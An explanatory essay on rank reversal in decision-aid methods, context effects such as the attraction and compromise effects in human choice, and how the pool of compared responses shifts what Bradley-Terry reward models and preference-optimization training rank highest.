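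But in this calculation the woman has changed her judgments about rareness, and nobody in the dispute denied that new judgments can produce a new ranking. In Belton and Gear's example, all the judgments about A, B and C stay the same. Schoner replied to the scarcity argument that if scarcity matters, it should be one of the criteria, as it is in Saaty's calculation. If the woman didn't care about rareness and judged the hats on style and price, AHP could still penalize her favorite for having a copy.

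Saaty and colleagues later argued that the number of similar options can't be an ordinary criterion, because it makes each option's score depend on the others, and most methods assume that options are independent. This is a fair criticism of methods that rate options one at a time without including how common they are in the rating, but it doesn't show that dividing by column sums measures scarcity correctly. The penalty for a copy depends on how an option's strengths are spread across the criteria, not on how much the user minds owning something common.

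Schoner also gives an example where the scarcity argument leads to an odd result. Someone judges summer activities on enjoyment and exercise, and tennis comes out ahead of golf. They discover hiking, which they rate the same as tennis on both criteria. AHP may now recommend golf, though the person prefers both tennis and hiking to it. Yet hiking is a different activity from tennis and doesn't make tennis any less enjoyable.

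Another example in Saaty's paper comes from his ally Ernest Forman. Susan is better than Jack at everything except computer skills, which their company badly needs, so it values Jack more. Then it hires John, who also has computer skills but is not as good as Jack, and Susan becomes more valuable than Jack. This seems right, but it depends on John having been hired. If he were just another applicant for a single job, his application would do nothing to meet the company's need for computer skills.

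Zalkind (2008), in *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies*, proposes a test for whether a rank reversal is justified. After a new option appears, the person can reconsider the scores, the weights, and even the list of criteria. A reversal is justified if they change any of these, but if they change nothing, the method is at fault. Zalkind's main example is a diner who orders salmon in an unfamiliar restaurant, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner hates both, but takes them as a sign of a good chef.

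Schoner proposes a stricter test, under which a justified reversal should persist after the new option is removed. The diner's reversal passes because the chef is no worse once the frogs' legs run out. The hat shopper's reversal seems reasonable but fails, because she would go back to her favorite if someone took the copy away. Both reversals pass Zalkind's test, whereas Belton and Gear's reversal fails both tests.

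Saaty also argued that people change their rankings when new options appear, and that a decision method should reflect this. Schoner answered that Kahneman and Tversky, whose experiments were often cited in support, presented such reversals as traps.

By the 2000s the two sides disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested. Saaty recommended fixed standards when people have no control over which options appear, as in university admissions, because fairness then requires a stable order. He would let the order change when the user chooses which options to consider. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP*, an earlier short paper, had similarly argued that rank reversal does not invalidate the method but obliges users to work out where it is suitable. But users have to know which situation they are in before they see the ranking. Schoner points out that an admissions committee could accept or reject the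 same student depending on which version of AHP it used.

### Reversals in other methods

Other popular methods reverse rankings for related reasons. TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution) rescales each criterion using all the options, then constructs an imaginary best option from the highest value on each criterion and an imaginary worst option from the lowest. An option scores well if it is close to the imaginary best and far from the imaginary worst. Adding an option can change the rescaling or either imaginary option. On Belton and Gear's numbers, TOPSIS ranks B ahead of A by 0.56 to 0.54, but adding a copy of B puts A ahead by 0.61 to 0.48.

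PROMETHEE compares options in pairs. In its simplest form, it scores option x against a rival y by adding up the weights of the criteria on which x beats y and subtracting the weights of those on which y beats x. It then averages these scores over all of x's rivals. This is a Borda count with criteria as the voters, so adding a weak option can change the winner, as it did in the opening example.

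ELECTRE also compares pairs, checking whether the criteria in favor of x carry enough weight and whether any criterion counts too strongly against it. With fixed thresholds, the result for a pair need not depend on other options. But the pairwise results can form cycles, as majority preferences can, or leave two options incomparable. Turning them into a ranking then requires a further step that uses all the options, and a new option can affect the order in that step.

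It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. Saaty and colleagues report that dividing by the sum, dividing by the maximum and using utility functions give the same ranking "with surprisingly high frequency", except when there are copies or near copies. That exception is important for AI because near copies are common. Only three of the 130 articles in Aires and Ferreira's review concern TOPSIS.

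There are better statistics on a different kind of instability, in which the options and everyone's preferences within each pair stay the same and only the number that stands for "better" changes. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) gives an example from a NASA manual for the planned Gateway station in lunar orbit. Astronauts compared 20 possible features of the living quarters and marked which was more important in each pair. The manual recorded "more important" as a ratio of 2 and a tie as 1. When Mazurek and Calvo ranked six of the features, trash removal scored 0.163 and a table for the room scored 0.162. When they replaced the 2 with a 6, the table ranked higher, by 0.147 to 0.137.

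The reversal arises from the way AHP handles inconsistent judgments. It looks for scores w that satisfy

C w = λ w

where C is the table of pairwise ratios and λ is its largest eigenvalue. In other words, each option gets credit for its ratio against every other option, in proportion to that option's own score. Changing all the ratios together changes how much credit comes from beating strong options rather than weak ones. The geometric mean method avoids this by multiplying the ratios in each option's row and taking the nth root, where n is the number of options. Raising every ratio to the power k simply raises every score to the power k, which leaves the order alone. In the NASA case this method gives trash removal and the table equal scores, so the reversal concerns two options with little between them.

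In *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices*, Calvo and Mazurek (2026) credit earlier researchers with the basic idea and use simulations to measure how common the effect is. For each number of options, they generated 5,000 random sets of judgments in which "better" meant a ratio of 2, then replaced the 2 with each whole number from 3 to 9.

| Number of options | Any change in AHP's ranking | Change of winner |
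|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 60.9% | 10.6% |
| 9 | 94.5% | 15.5% |

Discarding inconsistent judgments barely helps, since 94.2 percent of the nine-option cases that pass AHP's usual consistency test still show a change. But these judgments are random, a third of them are ties on average, and a case counts if a single pair changes order at any of the seven alternative ratios. Real judgments have more structure, so the figures for changes of winner are a better guide to the practical effect, though even those are probably too high. Developers face the same question when they turn annotators' labels, such as "slightly better" or "much better", into numbers.

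### Several rewards in one training run

Language models often learn from more than one reward, such as one for helpfulness and another for safety. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO scores each response, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training then makes a response more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

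When there are several rewards, the developer can standardize each one within the group and then add them up. This is convenient when the rewards are on different scales, but it recreates Belton and Gear's problem, with the standard deviation in place of the column sum. Suppose the model writes three responses, A, B and C, and then a useless one, D.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Result without D | Result with D |
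|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0.19 | 1.84 |
| C | 5 | 2 | −0.71 | −0.03 |
| D | 0 | 2 | – | −2.22 |

A is ahead of B until D joins the group, and then B is far ahead of A. A is 2 points more helpful than B and 1 point less safe, so its lead is

2/σ(helpfulness) − 1/σ(safety)

where σ is the standard deviation. D is so unhelpful that it stretches the spread of helpfulness from 0.82 to 2.28. The spread of safety hardly moves, going from 0.47 to 0.43. As a result, one point of safety goes from being worth 1.7 points of helpfulness to being worth 5.3. The developer never chose either rate.

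Larger groups don't solve this. As the group grows, each standard deviation approaches its value over all the responses the model might give to that prompt. The trade-off between helpfulness and safety then depends on how much the model's responses vary in each, so it shifts as training changes the model. If nearly all the responses are equally safe, tiny differences in safety can outweigh large differences in helpfulness.

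Adding the rewards before standardizing keeps the order fixed. The totals are 8 for A, 7 for B, 7 for C and 2 for D, and standardizing subtracts the same number from each total and divides by the same positive number, which can't change their order. Adding D still affects B, because it lowers the average from 7.33 to 6. This moves B from below average to above average, so training makes B more likely instead of less likely.

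This is less worrying than a reversal. If the developer only subtracts the average, then over many groups the push on B depends on whether B is better than what the model typically writes, which is reasonable. Once D becomes rare, the typical response improves and B falls below average again, while A stays ahead of B throughout.

Adding the rewards first also has drawbacks. A reward that runs from 0 to 100 will dominate one that runs from 0 to 1 unless someone decides how many points of one are worth a point of the other. B and C also get identical totals, though one is safer and the other more helpful. A compromise is to measure each reward's spread once, on a reference set of responses, and use those numbers throughout training. If the developer keeps the spreads measured on A, B and C, A stays 0.33 ahead of B whatever else the model writes. This is the same approach as Saaty's fixed standard,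 and here too the choice of reference set affects which response ranks first.

Saaty's case for letting ranks change is weak here. Nobody chooses which responses enter a group, just as nobody chooses who applies to a university, and Saaty himself says the order should be stable in such cases. Scarcity doesn't justify rank changes either, since a user who will read only one answer loses nothing if the model also wrote a near copy of it. A developer who wants varied answers can reward variety directly. The same concerns apply to rescaling each annotator's ratings and to leaderboards that combine several benchmarks.

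Developers can also have a judge compare the responses in a group with one another instead of scoring each one separately. Each response's reward is the share of the others that it beats. This is a Borda score with the group as the menu, so adding one clumsy answer to the group can reverse the order of two others.

Using a separate win rate for each reward limits the damage from one terrible response, because losing badly counts the same as losing narrowly. In the helpfulness and safety example, if ties count as half a win, A's two win rates add up to 1.25 and B's to 1 before D is added. Adding D makes the totals equal at 1.33, whereas standardized scores put B far ahead. But adding a second copy of D puts B ahead, 1.5 to 1.38.

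When win rates are calculated from the model's current output, training can undo the reversal. In the opening example, B has a higher expected win rate than A only while C makes up more than a fifth of what the model writes. C always has a lower win rate than A, so with enough training C becomes rare and A overtakes B. But if the original model wrote C often, a strong penalty for drifting from that model can keep C common enough for B to stay ahead of A.

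## Do people's preferences depend on what else is on offer, and is that a mistake?

In the reversals so far, the formula for combining opinions caused the change in ranking, and nobody's opinion of A and B changed. Experiments on choice suggest that a third option can also change the opinions. Psychologists distinguish three effects, depending on how the new option compares with the other two. In the similarity effect, a near-copy draws most of its support from the option it resembles. In the attraction effect, an option that is plainly worse than one of the originals makes that original more popular. In the compromise effect, an extreme option makes the option that is now in the middle more popular.

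### Three effects of a third option

The similarity effect is the "cat" and "feline" problem occurring in one person's choices. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) retells an example from the economist Gerard Debreu. A music lover usually picks a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony over one of a Debussy quartet. Then the shop adds a second recording of the same symphony, with the same orchestra but a different conductor. The music lover now divides the Beethoven choices between the two recordings, and Debussy becomes the most frequent pick.

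The psychologist Amos Tversky explained this in 1972 with a theory called elimination by aspects. The chooser considers one feature at a time, picked partly at random, and drops every option that lacks it. If 60 percent of the time the music lover thinks first of a feature only Beethoven has, and 40 percent of the time of a feature only Debussy has, then Debussy is chosen 40 percent of the time whether there are one or two Beethoven options. When there are two, each is chosen 30 percent of the time.

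Exploring Economics' *The Quirks of Human Decisions* describes how Tversky tested the theory on three kinds of task. Participants judged numbers of dots, chose between gambles and picked the best college applicants on several criteria. Luce's condition roughly held for the dots, where only the number mattered, but failed for the gambles and the applicants, where people chose the option unlike the others more often than the condition predicts.

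This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Rieskamp and colleagues explain that the same shares can arise because one person's attention shifts or because different people have different, stable priorities.

The attraction effect is harder to explain away. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices in six product classes, describing each product with two numbers. For example, one beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. An added option, or decoy, that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40 would be clearly worse than the cheap beer (the target) but not clearly worse than the expensive one (the competitor). On average, adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points, though students chose the decoy only about 2 percent of the time.

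This violates regularity, the condition that adding an option can't raise the probability of choosing one that was already there. Any group of people with fixed rankings obeys it, however much they disagree, because a new option can only replace some people's favorites. Differences in taste can therefore produce the similarity effect but not a rise in the target's share, so at least some of the students must have chosen differently because of the decoy.

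Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again from the same sets, with the decoys removed. In 69 cases a student switched from the target to the competitor, and in 40 cases a student switched the other way. The target's overall share was 56 percent with the decoy and 53 percent without it. Huber and colleagues attributed this smaller effect to students repeating their earlier answers.

One proposed explanation resembles the rescaling problem in AHP and GRPO. The decoy beer widens the range of quality on the menu from 20 points to 30, which could make the expensive beer's 20-point advantage look smaller. Decoys that widened the range in this way worked best, adding 13 percentage points to the target's share, compared with 4 for decoys that only added an intermediate value on the other attribute. But the explanation also predicts that a decoy rated 30 would work better than one rated 40,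 and moving the decoy further out made no difference.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, suggests that a decoy works by giving people a reason to choose the option that beats it. Someone torn between two beers can justify choosing the cheaper one by saying that it is clearly better than a third. In an experiment with 372 students, 39 percent chose a car with a smoother ride over one with better mileage. That share rose to 62 percent when the menu included a slightly rougher car with the same mileage as the smooth one, and fell to 23 percent when the decoy was a worse version of the economical car. The effect was about 17 points larger among students Simonson had warned they might have to justify their choices to the class.

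Simonson also predicted the compromise effect and found it in the same experiment. The clearest case involves calculator batteries, because the third battery was listed but unavailable, so every student could choose only between the same two.

| Unavailable battery on the list | Chose 12 hours of life, 2% chance of corrosion | Chose 14 hours of life, 4% chance of corrosion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours, 0% | 66% | 34% |
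| 16 hours, 6% | 40% | 60% |

Most people favored whichever battery was in the middle. Across five product classes, an option's share was 17.5 points higher on average when it was the middle one. Having to justify the choice made little difference this time.

The middle option is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know what the people judging them will like, since it can't be very far from anyone's ideal. Tversky and Simonson later proposed another explanation, that people give extra weight to large disadvantages and the middle option has only small ones. Rieskamp and colleagues show that this theory can't produce the similarity effect, while elimination by aspects can't produce the compromise effect.

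Showing people only two options at a time doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment that Rieskamp and colleagues describe, 59 percent of choices favored a 29 percent chance of $3 over a 5 percent chance of $17.50, and 72 percent favored the $17.50 gamble over a 9 percent chance of $9.70. From these figures, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that people choose the $3 gamble over the $9.70 gamble 79 percent of the time, but they did so only 51 percent of the time. The likely reason is that 5 percent and 9 percent look much alike, so people comparing those two gambles concentrate on the prizes. Likewise, an annotator comparing two chatbot answers of equal length might concentrate on tone.

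Changing the alternative can even reverse which of two options people choose more often. Another experiment used two gambles that paid nothing on average, one with swings of around 5 cents and the other with swings of around 50 cents. When the alternative was a sure loss of 1 cent, people chose the small gamble 75 percent of the time and the large one 56 percent. When it was a sure gain of 1 cent, the figures were 30 and 50 percent. Giving each gamble a single fixed score can't reproduce both results. The pattern could arise without any change in what people value, because a difference of 1 cent is easier to notice when the swings are small.

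### Numbers, pictures and words

The attraction effect is well documented in choices between rows of numbers. Simonson mentions two studies in which the effect persisted when participants actually played a gamble they had chosen. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013) reported all three effects in a single perceptual task, in which participants judged which rectangle was largest.

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) doubt that the effect is common outside such experiments. They found only five earlier studies that reported it with less stylized options, including Trueblood's, and couldn't replicate any of them. They ran 38 studies in all. The effect appeared in four of the five cases where people saw only numbers, and in two of the five where numbers came with a picture or a description. It appeared in none of the 27 where people could see, taste or otherwise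 judge at least one attribute without a number.

Their best evidence comes from showing the same options in two ways. They gave a gamble's chance of winning either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality either as a rating or as a photo.

| Target | Attribute shown as | Share without decoy | Share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble with a $516 prize | number | 14% | 28% |
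| | picture | 24% | 26% |
| Gamble with a $33 prize | number | 21% | 37% |
| | picture | 34% | 35% |
| Cheaper television | number | 33% | 57% |
| | picture | 53% | 35% |

The drop in the last row suggests that a bad version can make people like the good one less, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. The drop didn't recur when they repeated the television study with about 4,000 people online, but they report similar drops elsewhere. For instance, offering diluted grape Kool-Aid cut the share choosing normal grape over cherry from 53 to 39 percent.

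Most of these drops may have a duller explanation. In the 19 studies that used natural products such as drinks, fruit and films, the target lost about 6 points on average, and the decoy's average share was also about 6 percent. On the whole, then, the decoy seems to have taken its few choices from the product it resembled and left the competitor alone. That is the similarity effect. (Bottled water was an exception. The target lost 18 points after the addition of something called Duck Fart Spring Water, which only 2 percent chose.)

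Much like someone tasting a drink, an annotator who reads a chatbot's answer judges the thing itself and not a row of ratings. If the results carry over, adding a clumsy cautious answer should do little to make the good cautious answer more attractive. Experiments with product descriptions give some direct support for this. An earlier study had found an attraction effect when quality was given as a number with a verbal explanation. Frederick and colleagues replicated the effect with those materials, but it disappeared when they removed the number and kept the words. However, a line about a product differs greatly from several paragraphs of advice, so direct tests on AI responses are a better guide.

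The annotation form could also reintroduce numbers by asking for ratings. The decoy raised the target television's share from 34 to 41 percent when people rated each television's picture before choosing, but had no significant effect when they chose first and rated afterwards. A similar study with gambles found no attraction effect in either order, so the evidence is limited. Still, having annotators score every response for accuracy, helpfulness and tone before picking a favorite makes the task more like the experiments in which decoys affect choices.

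### When is menu dependence a mistake?

Sen's polite guest, who takes an apple only when it isn't the last one, violates condition α. In a 1993 paper, Sen used examples like this to argue that choices can't be inconsistent on their own. Two statements can contradict each other, but whether two choices conflict depends on what the person is trying to do. The guest would be making a mistake if they simply wanted as much fruit as possible, but not if they want an apple without depriving anyone else.

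On this view, one has to know why the menu affected a preference before calling the effect an error. The menu could matter for at least three reasons: it may carry information, change what an act means, or trigger a bias.

The diner who changes their order on hearing that the kitchen serves frogs' legs is responding to information, and a good review of the chef would have done the same job. For an illustration with AI responses, suppose a user who takes blood pressure medication asks about ibuprofen for a headache. Answer A says to go ahead, and answer B says to check with a pharmacist first. An annotator finds B fussy and prefers A. Then they see C, a rambling answer which mentions that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of these drugs. They still dislike C, but they now prefer B to A, and they would be right to keep that preference after C is gone. (If C had made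 the danger up, the change of mind would be just as understandable, but the new label would be worse than the old one.)

The guest's choice depends on what the act means. Huber and colleagues mention a similar case, a diner who never orders the most expensive dish and so will consider the $40 steak once the menu also has a $60 lobster. Suppose an AI assistant has to arrange a meeting and can either book Room 1 or suggest a café. If Room 1 is the last free room in the office, an annotator might prefer the café. If the assistant could also book Room 2, the annotator might prefer Room 1 to the café, because that would leave a room for somebody else.

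This depends on which rooms are free, not on which responses the annotator sees. If Room 2 is free but none of the sampled responses proposes booking it, booking Room 1 still doesn't take the last room. An annotator sees only a few of the responses the system could have written, unlike a dinner guest, who sees everything in the fruit basket. So the last-apple argument will rarely justify a preference that changes with the sample of responses.

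The attraction effect looks like a bias. Suppose an annotator is scoring two summaries of a report. Summary A is short and omits a minor point, while summary B is complete but long. The annotator slightly prefers A. After we add summary C, which is as long as B but missing a section, the annotator switches to B because it is obviously better than C. But B being better than C has no bearing on whether B is better than A.

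Choices like this can sometimes be defended as responses to information. Huber and colleagues suggest that people may take the decoy for a popular product and infer that many buyers want something like it. That guess might be reasonable in a real shop, since shops tend to stock what sells, but not when an experimenter made up the options or a language model generated an extra draft. In his compromise experiment, Simonson told students the range of values across the whole market, such as 6 to 98 functions for a calculator, so they had less need to infer it from the options they saw. They still leaned toward the middle of the three options.

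The rectangle task has a right answer, so a decoy that changes people's judgments of size must be causing some of them to make mistakes. Most questions about chatbot answers have no right answer to check against. Schoner's test, which checks whether the new preference survives when the third option is removed, helps to identify cases where that option gave people information. But it doesn't separate manners from bias, because both the guest and the person misled by a decoy may switch back. To tell those two apart, one has to ask whether the person would stand by both choices after seeing the two menus side by side, and whether their reason has anything to do with the two options being compared.

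### Redescribing the options

A defender of menu independence can reply that Sen's guest never violated it, because taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two apples. Schoner's answer to the hat shopper, that scarcity should be one of her criteria, works the same way, because adding a copy of the hat then changes the option she is considering.

But anyone could give this reply. Morgenbesser's diner, who switches to blueberry pie on hearing that there is also cherry, could claim to have chosen "blueberry pie when cherry is available", which wasn't an option before. Huber's students could say they wanted a $1.80 beer offered alongside a worse one. If we write the whole menu into the description of every option, no option appears on two different menus, so menu independence holds whatever people choose.

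Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, similarly object to one view of human rationality because no evidence could refute it and it leaves the concept of an error empty. Peitler and Schlag raise a closely related worry about a planner who can pick whatever context suits a decision.

The obvious fix is to allow a new description only when it mentions something the person has reason to care about, other than the mere presence of another option. The last apple qualifies because another guest may go hungry. The availability of cherry pie doesn't, unless the diner learns something about the blueberry pie from it. This restores some content to menu independence, but somebody now has to decide which reasons are good ones, and that can't be determined from the choices alone, as Sen would presumably agree. Both sides then accept the guest's behavior and reject the pie eater's,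 and they differ mainly over whether the guest satisfies the condition or is a legitimate exception to it.

Redescription is more useful to AI developers as a practical step than as a defense of the condition, because they can add the relevant fact to what every annotator and the reward model receive. If the prompt lists the free rooms, the score for "book Room 1" can depend on whether it is the last one, without reference to the other drafts. If annotators get a reliable note about ibuprofen and blood pressure drugs, their view of A and B no longer depends on whether somebody sampled C. In the summaries example, the developer could add only that a worse long summary was also on the screen, which is no reason to prefer B. Whether a model should be given the rest of the menu anyway, for instance to correct for such biases, is a separate question.

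## What does a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons rank?

Adding response C to the comparison pool can make a trained reward model rank B above A when it previously ranked A above B, even if each annotator's ranking stays the same. This can happen because, with enough data and no constraints on the score each response can receive, the model ranks responses by their Borda scores over the pool.

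Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the canonical choice. If σ(t) stands for 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), x beats y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)). Training looks for the scores r that make the annotators' choices as likely as possible. In practice, it minimizes a loss that sums this term over all comparisons:

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

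If A's score is 0.41 above B's, an annotator who picks A adds 0.51 to the loss, and one who picks B adds 0.92. Raising A's score further would reduce the first number and increase the second, and training converges to the gap where these two effects balance.

### Why the scores follow win rates

Take a single prompt, and suppose annotators compare an unlimited number of pairs, with both responses drawn from the pool. For two responses y and z, let d be r(y) − r(z) and let P be the share of annotators who prefer y. The average loss on this pair is

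−P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log σ(−d)

The slope of this expression in d is σ(d) − P, the predicted win rate minus the real one. At the best value of r(y), these slopes average to zero over all the opponents z in the pool, so

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z) = Borda(y)

Now define f(t) as the average over z of σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every response, and it increases with t. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), the response with the higher Borda score always gets the higher reward score, which completes the proof. (A response paired with itself counts as a tie and adds the same amount to both sides.)

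*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* states the balancing condition in terms of sport, where each team's expected number of wins must equal its actual number. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had this condition in the late 1920s, in work on chess tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. These early writers assumed that the results followed the model. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the modern theorem, which drops that assumption. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to training from human feedback when all pairs are equally common.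 The proof above follows the version in Halpern and colleagues' survey, which allows any pool.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also interpret a response's Borda score as its percentile in each annotator's ranking of the pool, averaged over annotators.

The theorem describes an idealized reward model, and the scores that minimize its loss may be infinite. If no annotator ever preferred C to anything else, training could always reduce the loss by lowering C's score. Developers can prevent this with a small penalty on scores far from zero, which Siththaranjan and colleagues include in their proof.

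A bigger complication is that a real reward model can't set each response's score independently. It uses one network for all prompts and responses, so correcting one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features of each response. Such a model can score y below z even when every annotator prefers y, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons get this one wrong. This couldn't happen if each score could be set independently. Real reward models will therefore depart from the Borda order in places, though there is no obvious reason their errors should cancel the influence of the pool.

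Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theory in a small simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options up to 0.8 were worth their own number to everybody. Options above 0.8 were worth twice their number to half the population and nothing to the other half. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores, not the average values. An option numbered 0.85, for example, is worth 0.85 on average but has the same Borda score as an option worth about 0.38 to everybody.

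### How the cautious answer overtakes the direct one

In the running example, 60 annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. With only A and B in the data, A scores 0.41 above B, as before. If all three pairs are equally common, the fit puts B 0.31 above A, and C 1.24 below A. These scores imply the following predictions:

| | Annotators who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
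| A is better than B | 60% | 42% |
| A is better than C | 60% | 78% |
| B is better than C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts every pairwise percentage incorrectly but matches each response's total across its comparisons. For A, the actual percentages are 60 and 60, and the predicted ones are 42 and 78, so both totals are 120. The model predicts that 58 percent of annotators prefer B to A, when 60 percent actually prefer A. Collecting more comparisons would not help, since training reaches these same scores with unlimited data.

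The size of the error depends on how common C is. In the next table, A and B split the rest of the pool equally.

| C's share of the pool | A's score minus B's | Predicted share who prefer A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.21 | 55% |
| 20% | 0 | 50% |
| 33% | −0.31 | 42% |
| 50% | −0.76 | 32% |

In general, B's Borda score exceeds A's by 0.5c − 0.1, where c is C's share of the pool, so B ranks above A when c is more than one fifth.

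### Who fills the pool

The source of the candidate responses therefore affects which behavior the reward model ranks highest. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that the best-fitting reward depends on the model that generated the data. Two companies could hire the same annotators and ask the same questions, yet end up with opposite rankings of A and B because one company's model writes clumsy, cautious drafts more often. This could happen without either company intending it, since engineers may choose sampling settings and filters for reasons unrelated to anyone's values.

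Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show how far the pool can move a response. They mainly study identity preference optimization (IPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons. Under IPO, the link to Borda scores is explicit:

new probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × e^(β × Borda(y))

The reference is the model that training starts from or is meant to stay close to, and β sets how hard training pushes away from it. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any number of responses above two, some majority preferences rank the responses clearly from best to worst, yet the choice of pool can put the best response in any position except last. It can't come last because it gets at least half the votes against every other response, so its Borda score is at least the pool's average, which is exactly one half.

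They also prove that whenever there is a Condorcet winner, some pool puts it first. One such pool consists almost entirely of the Condorcet winner itself, so every other response is compared mostly with one that beats it. No fixed pool works for all preferences, though, so a developer would need some idea of the winner beforehand. Chen and colleagues think the required pools are realistic, because a well-trained model writes good responses more often than bad ones. That seems right when people agree on which responses are good, but when they disagree, how often a model writes an answer is weaker evidence that most people prefer it.

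Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators may also gain by misreporting their preferences, because the fit is a Borda count. When all three pairs are equally common, 21 of the 60 annotators who prefer A could restore A's lead by claiming to prefer C to B. Few annotators will know enough about the pool to try this, but an organized group of users who rate a chatbot's answers might.

### When the model fills its own pool

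Many developers repeat the process, collecting new comparisons on the latest model's output, so the pool changes as training proceeds. Suppose a model initially writes A 30 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 40 percent. In each round, annotators compare the current model's responses, and the developer trains the next model using IPO with β = 2 and the current model as the reference.

| After round | A | B | C |
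|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| 2 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 51% | 9% |
| 4 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 49% | 48% | 3% |

B gains most until C falls below a fifth of the output. A then starts to catch up and takes the lead in round 5. A company that stopped after three rounds would release a model that favors B, even though carrying on would produce one that favors A with no change in the annotators' opinions.

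If majority preferences form a cycle, repeated training may never settle. Chen and colleagues analyze three responses, each of which beats the next by the same margin. When each round uses the previous model as its reference and draws at least some of the pool from it, the model keeps cycling among the three, because whichever response becomes common makes the one that beats it score well in the next round. Keeping the reference fixed or mixing in responses from a fixed source helps, provided that each round's training isn't too aggressive. They report the same kinds of behavior under direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model.

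### From small score gaps to large differences in behavior

For the standard method, in which a reward model comes first, Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of the final training step:

new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × e^(β × r(y))

Here β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write A and B, and the reward model puts B 0.31 ahead. When the trained model writes one of the two, it writes B 58 percent of the time with β = 1 and over 95 percent of the time with β = 10. If C had never been in the pool, A would have been 0.41 ahead, and the model trained with β = 10 would have written A 98 percent of the time. At β = 10, adding C, one clumsy draft, to the comparisons therefore almost completely reverses the model's behavior on this prompt.

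Small changes in the mix of annotators can have the same effect. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people whose combined preferences over three responses form a cycle. When the types are equally common, all three responses get the same score. If the first type is slightly rarer than the others, the first response scores highest, and if that type is slightly more common, the second response does. A language model trained only to maximize the score would switch completely between these two responses.

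### When the pool doesn't matter

If a single Bradley-Terry model describes everyone's choices, the pool affects how quickly the estimates become precise but not the ideal scores. In that case, there are scores for which σ(r(y) − r(z)) equals P(y beats z) for every pair. The two sides of the balancing condition then match for each opponent separately, so they match for any average of opponents.

Hamilton and colleagues describe a simple test of whether choices fit a Bradley-Terry model. For any three options, the chance that three separate comparisons produce the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" must equal the chance that they produce the reverse cycle. The running example fails this test because the first chance is 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the second is zero, since nobody prefers C to B. Even if each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model, their combined choices usually fit no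 single set of scores when the annotators' own scores differ.

However, the defense doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula to be exactly right. Chen and colleagues show that, under IPO, the pool can't change the order if preferences are strongly transitive. Strong transitivity means that when majorities rank x above y and y above z, the majority for x over z is at least as large as each of the other two. The higher-ranked of any two responses then does at least as well against every opponent, and therefore on average over any pool. The same reasoning applies to a reward model's Borda order. Many standard models of noisy choice, including Bradley-Terry, satisfy strong transitivity.

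The running example violates strong transitivity, because A beats C by only 60 to 40 while B beats C by 100 to 0. Such violations seem likely wherever people disagree about the type of answer they want but agree about quality within each type. For instance, almost everyone prefers a clear refusal to a muddled one, even if they are split on whether the model should refuse. Strong transitivity is more plausible for questions such as which summary contains fewer mistakes, where people disagree mostly because of carelessness.

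For their experiments with real data, Chen and colleagues built sets of preferences from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses, and used 4,924 strongly transitive cases and 118 cyclic ones. These counts don't show that strong transitivity is the norm or measure how often people disagree, because the researchers produced the preferences by choosing a rating criterion at random for each pair and applying a formula to the difference in ratings. They also used only these two kinds of case, which leaves out examples like A, B and C, where there is no cycle and the pool still matters.

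In another defense, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned order matches the order of how much people value each response on average, if individual departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each. That assumption is reasonable for random error but much less so for disagreement about values, because someone who likes B more than most people do will probably like C more as well.

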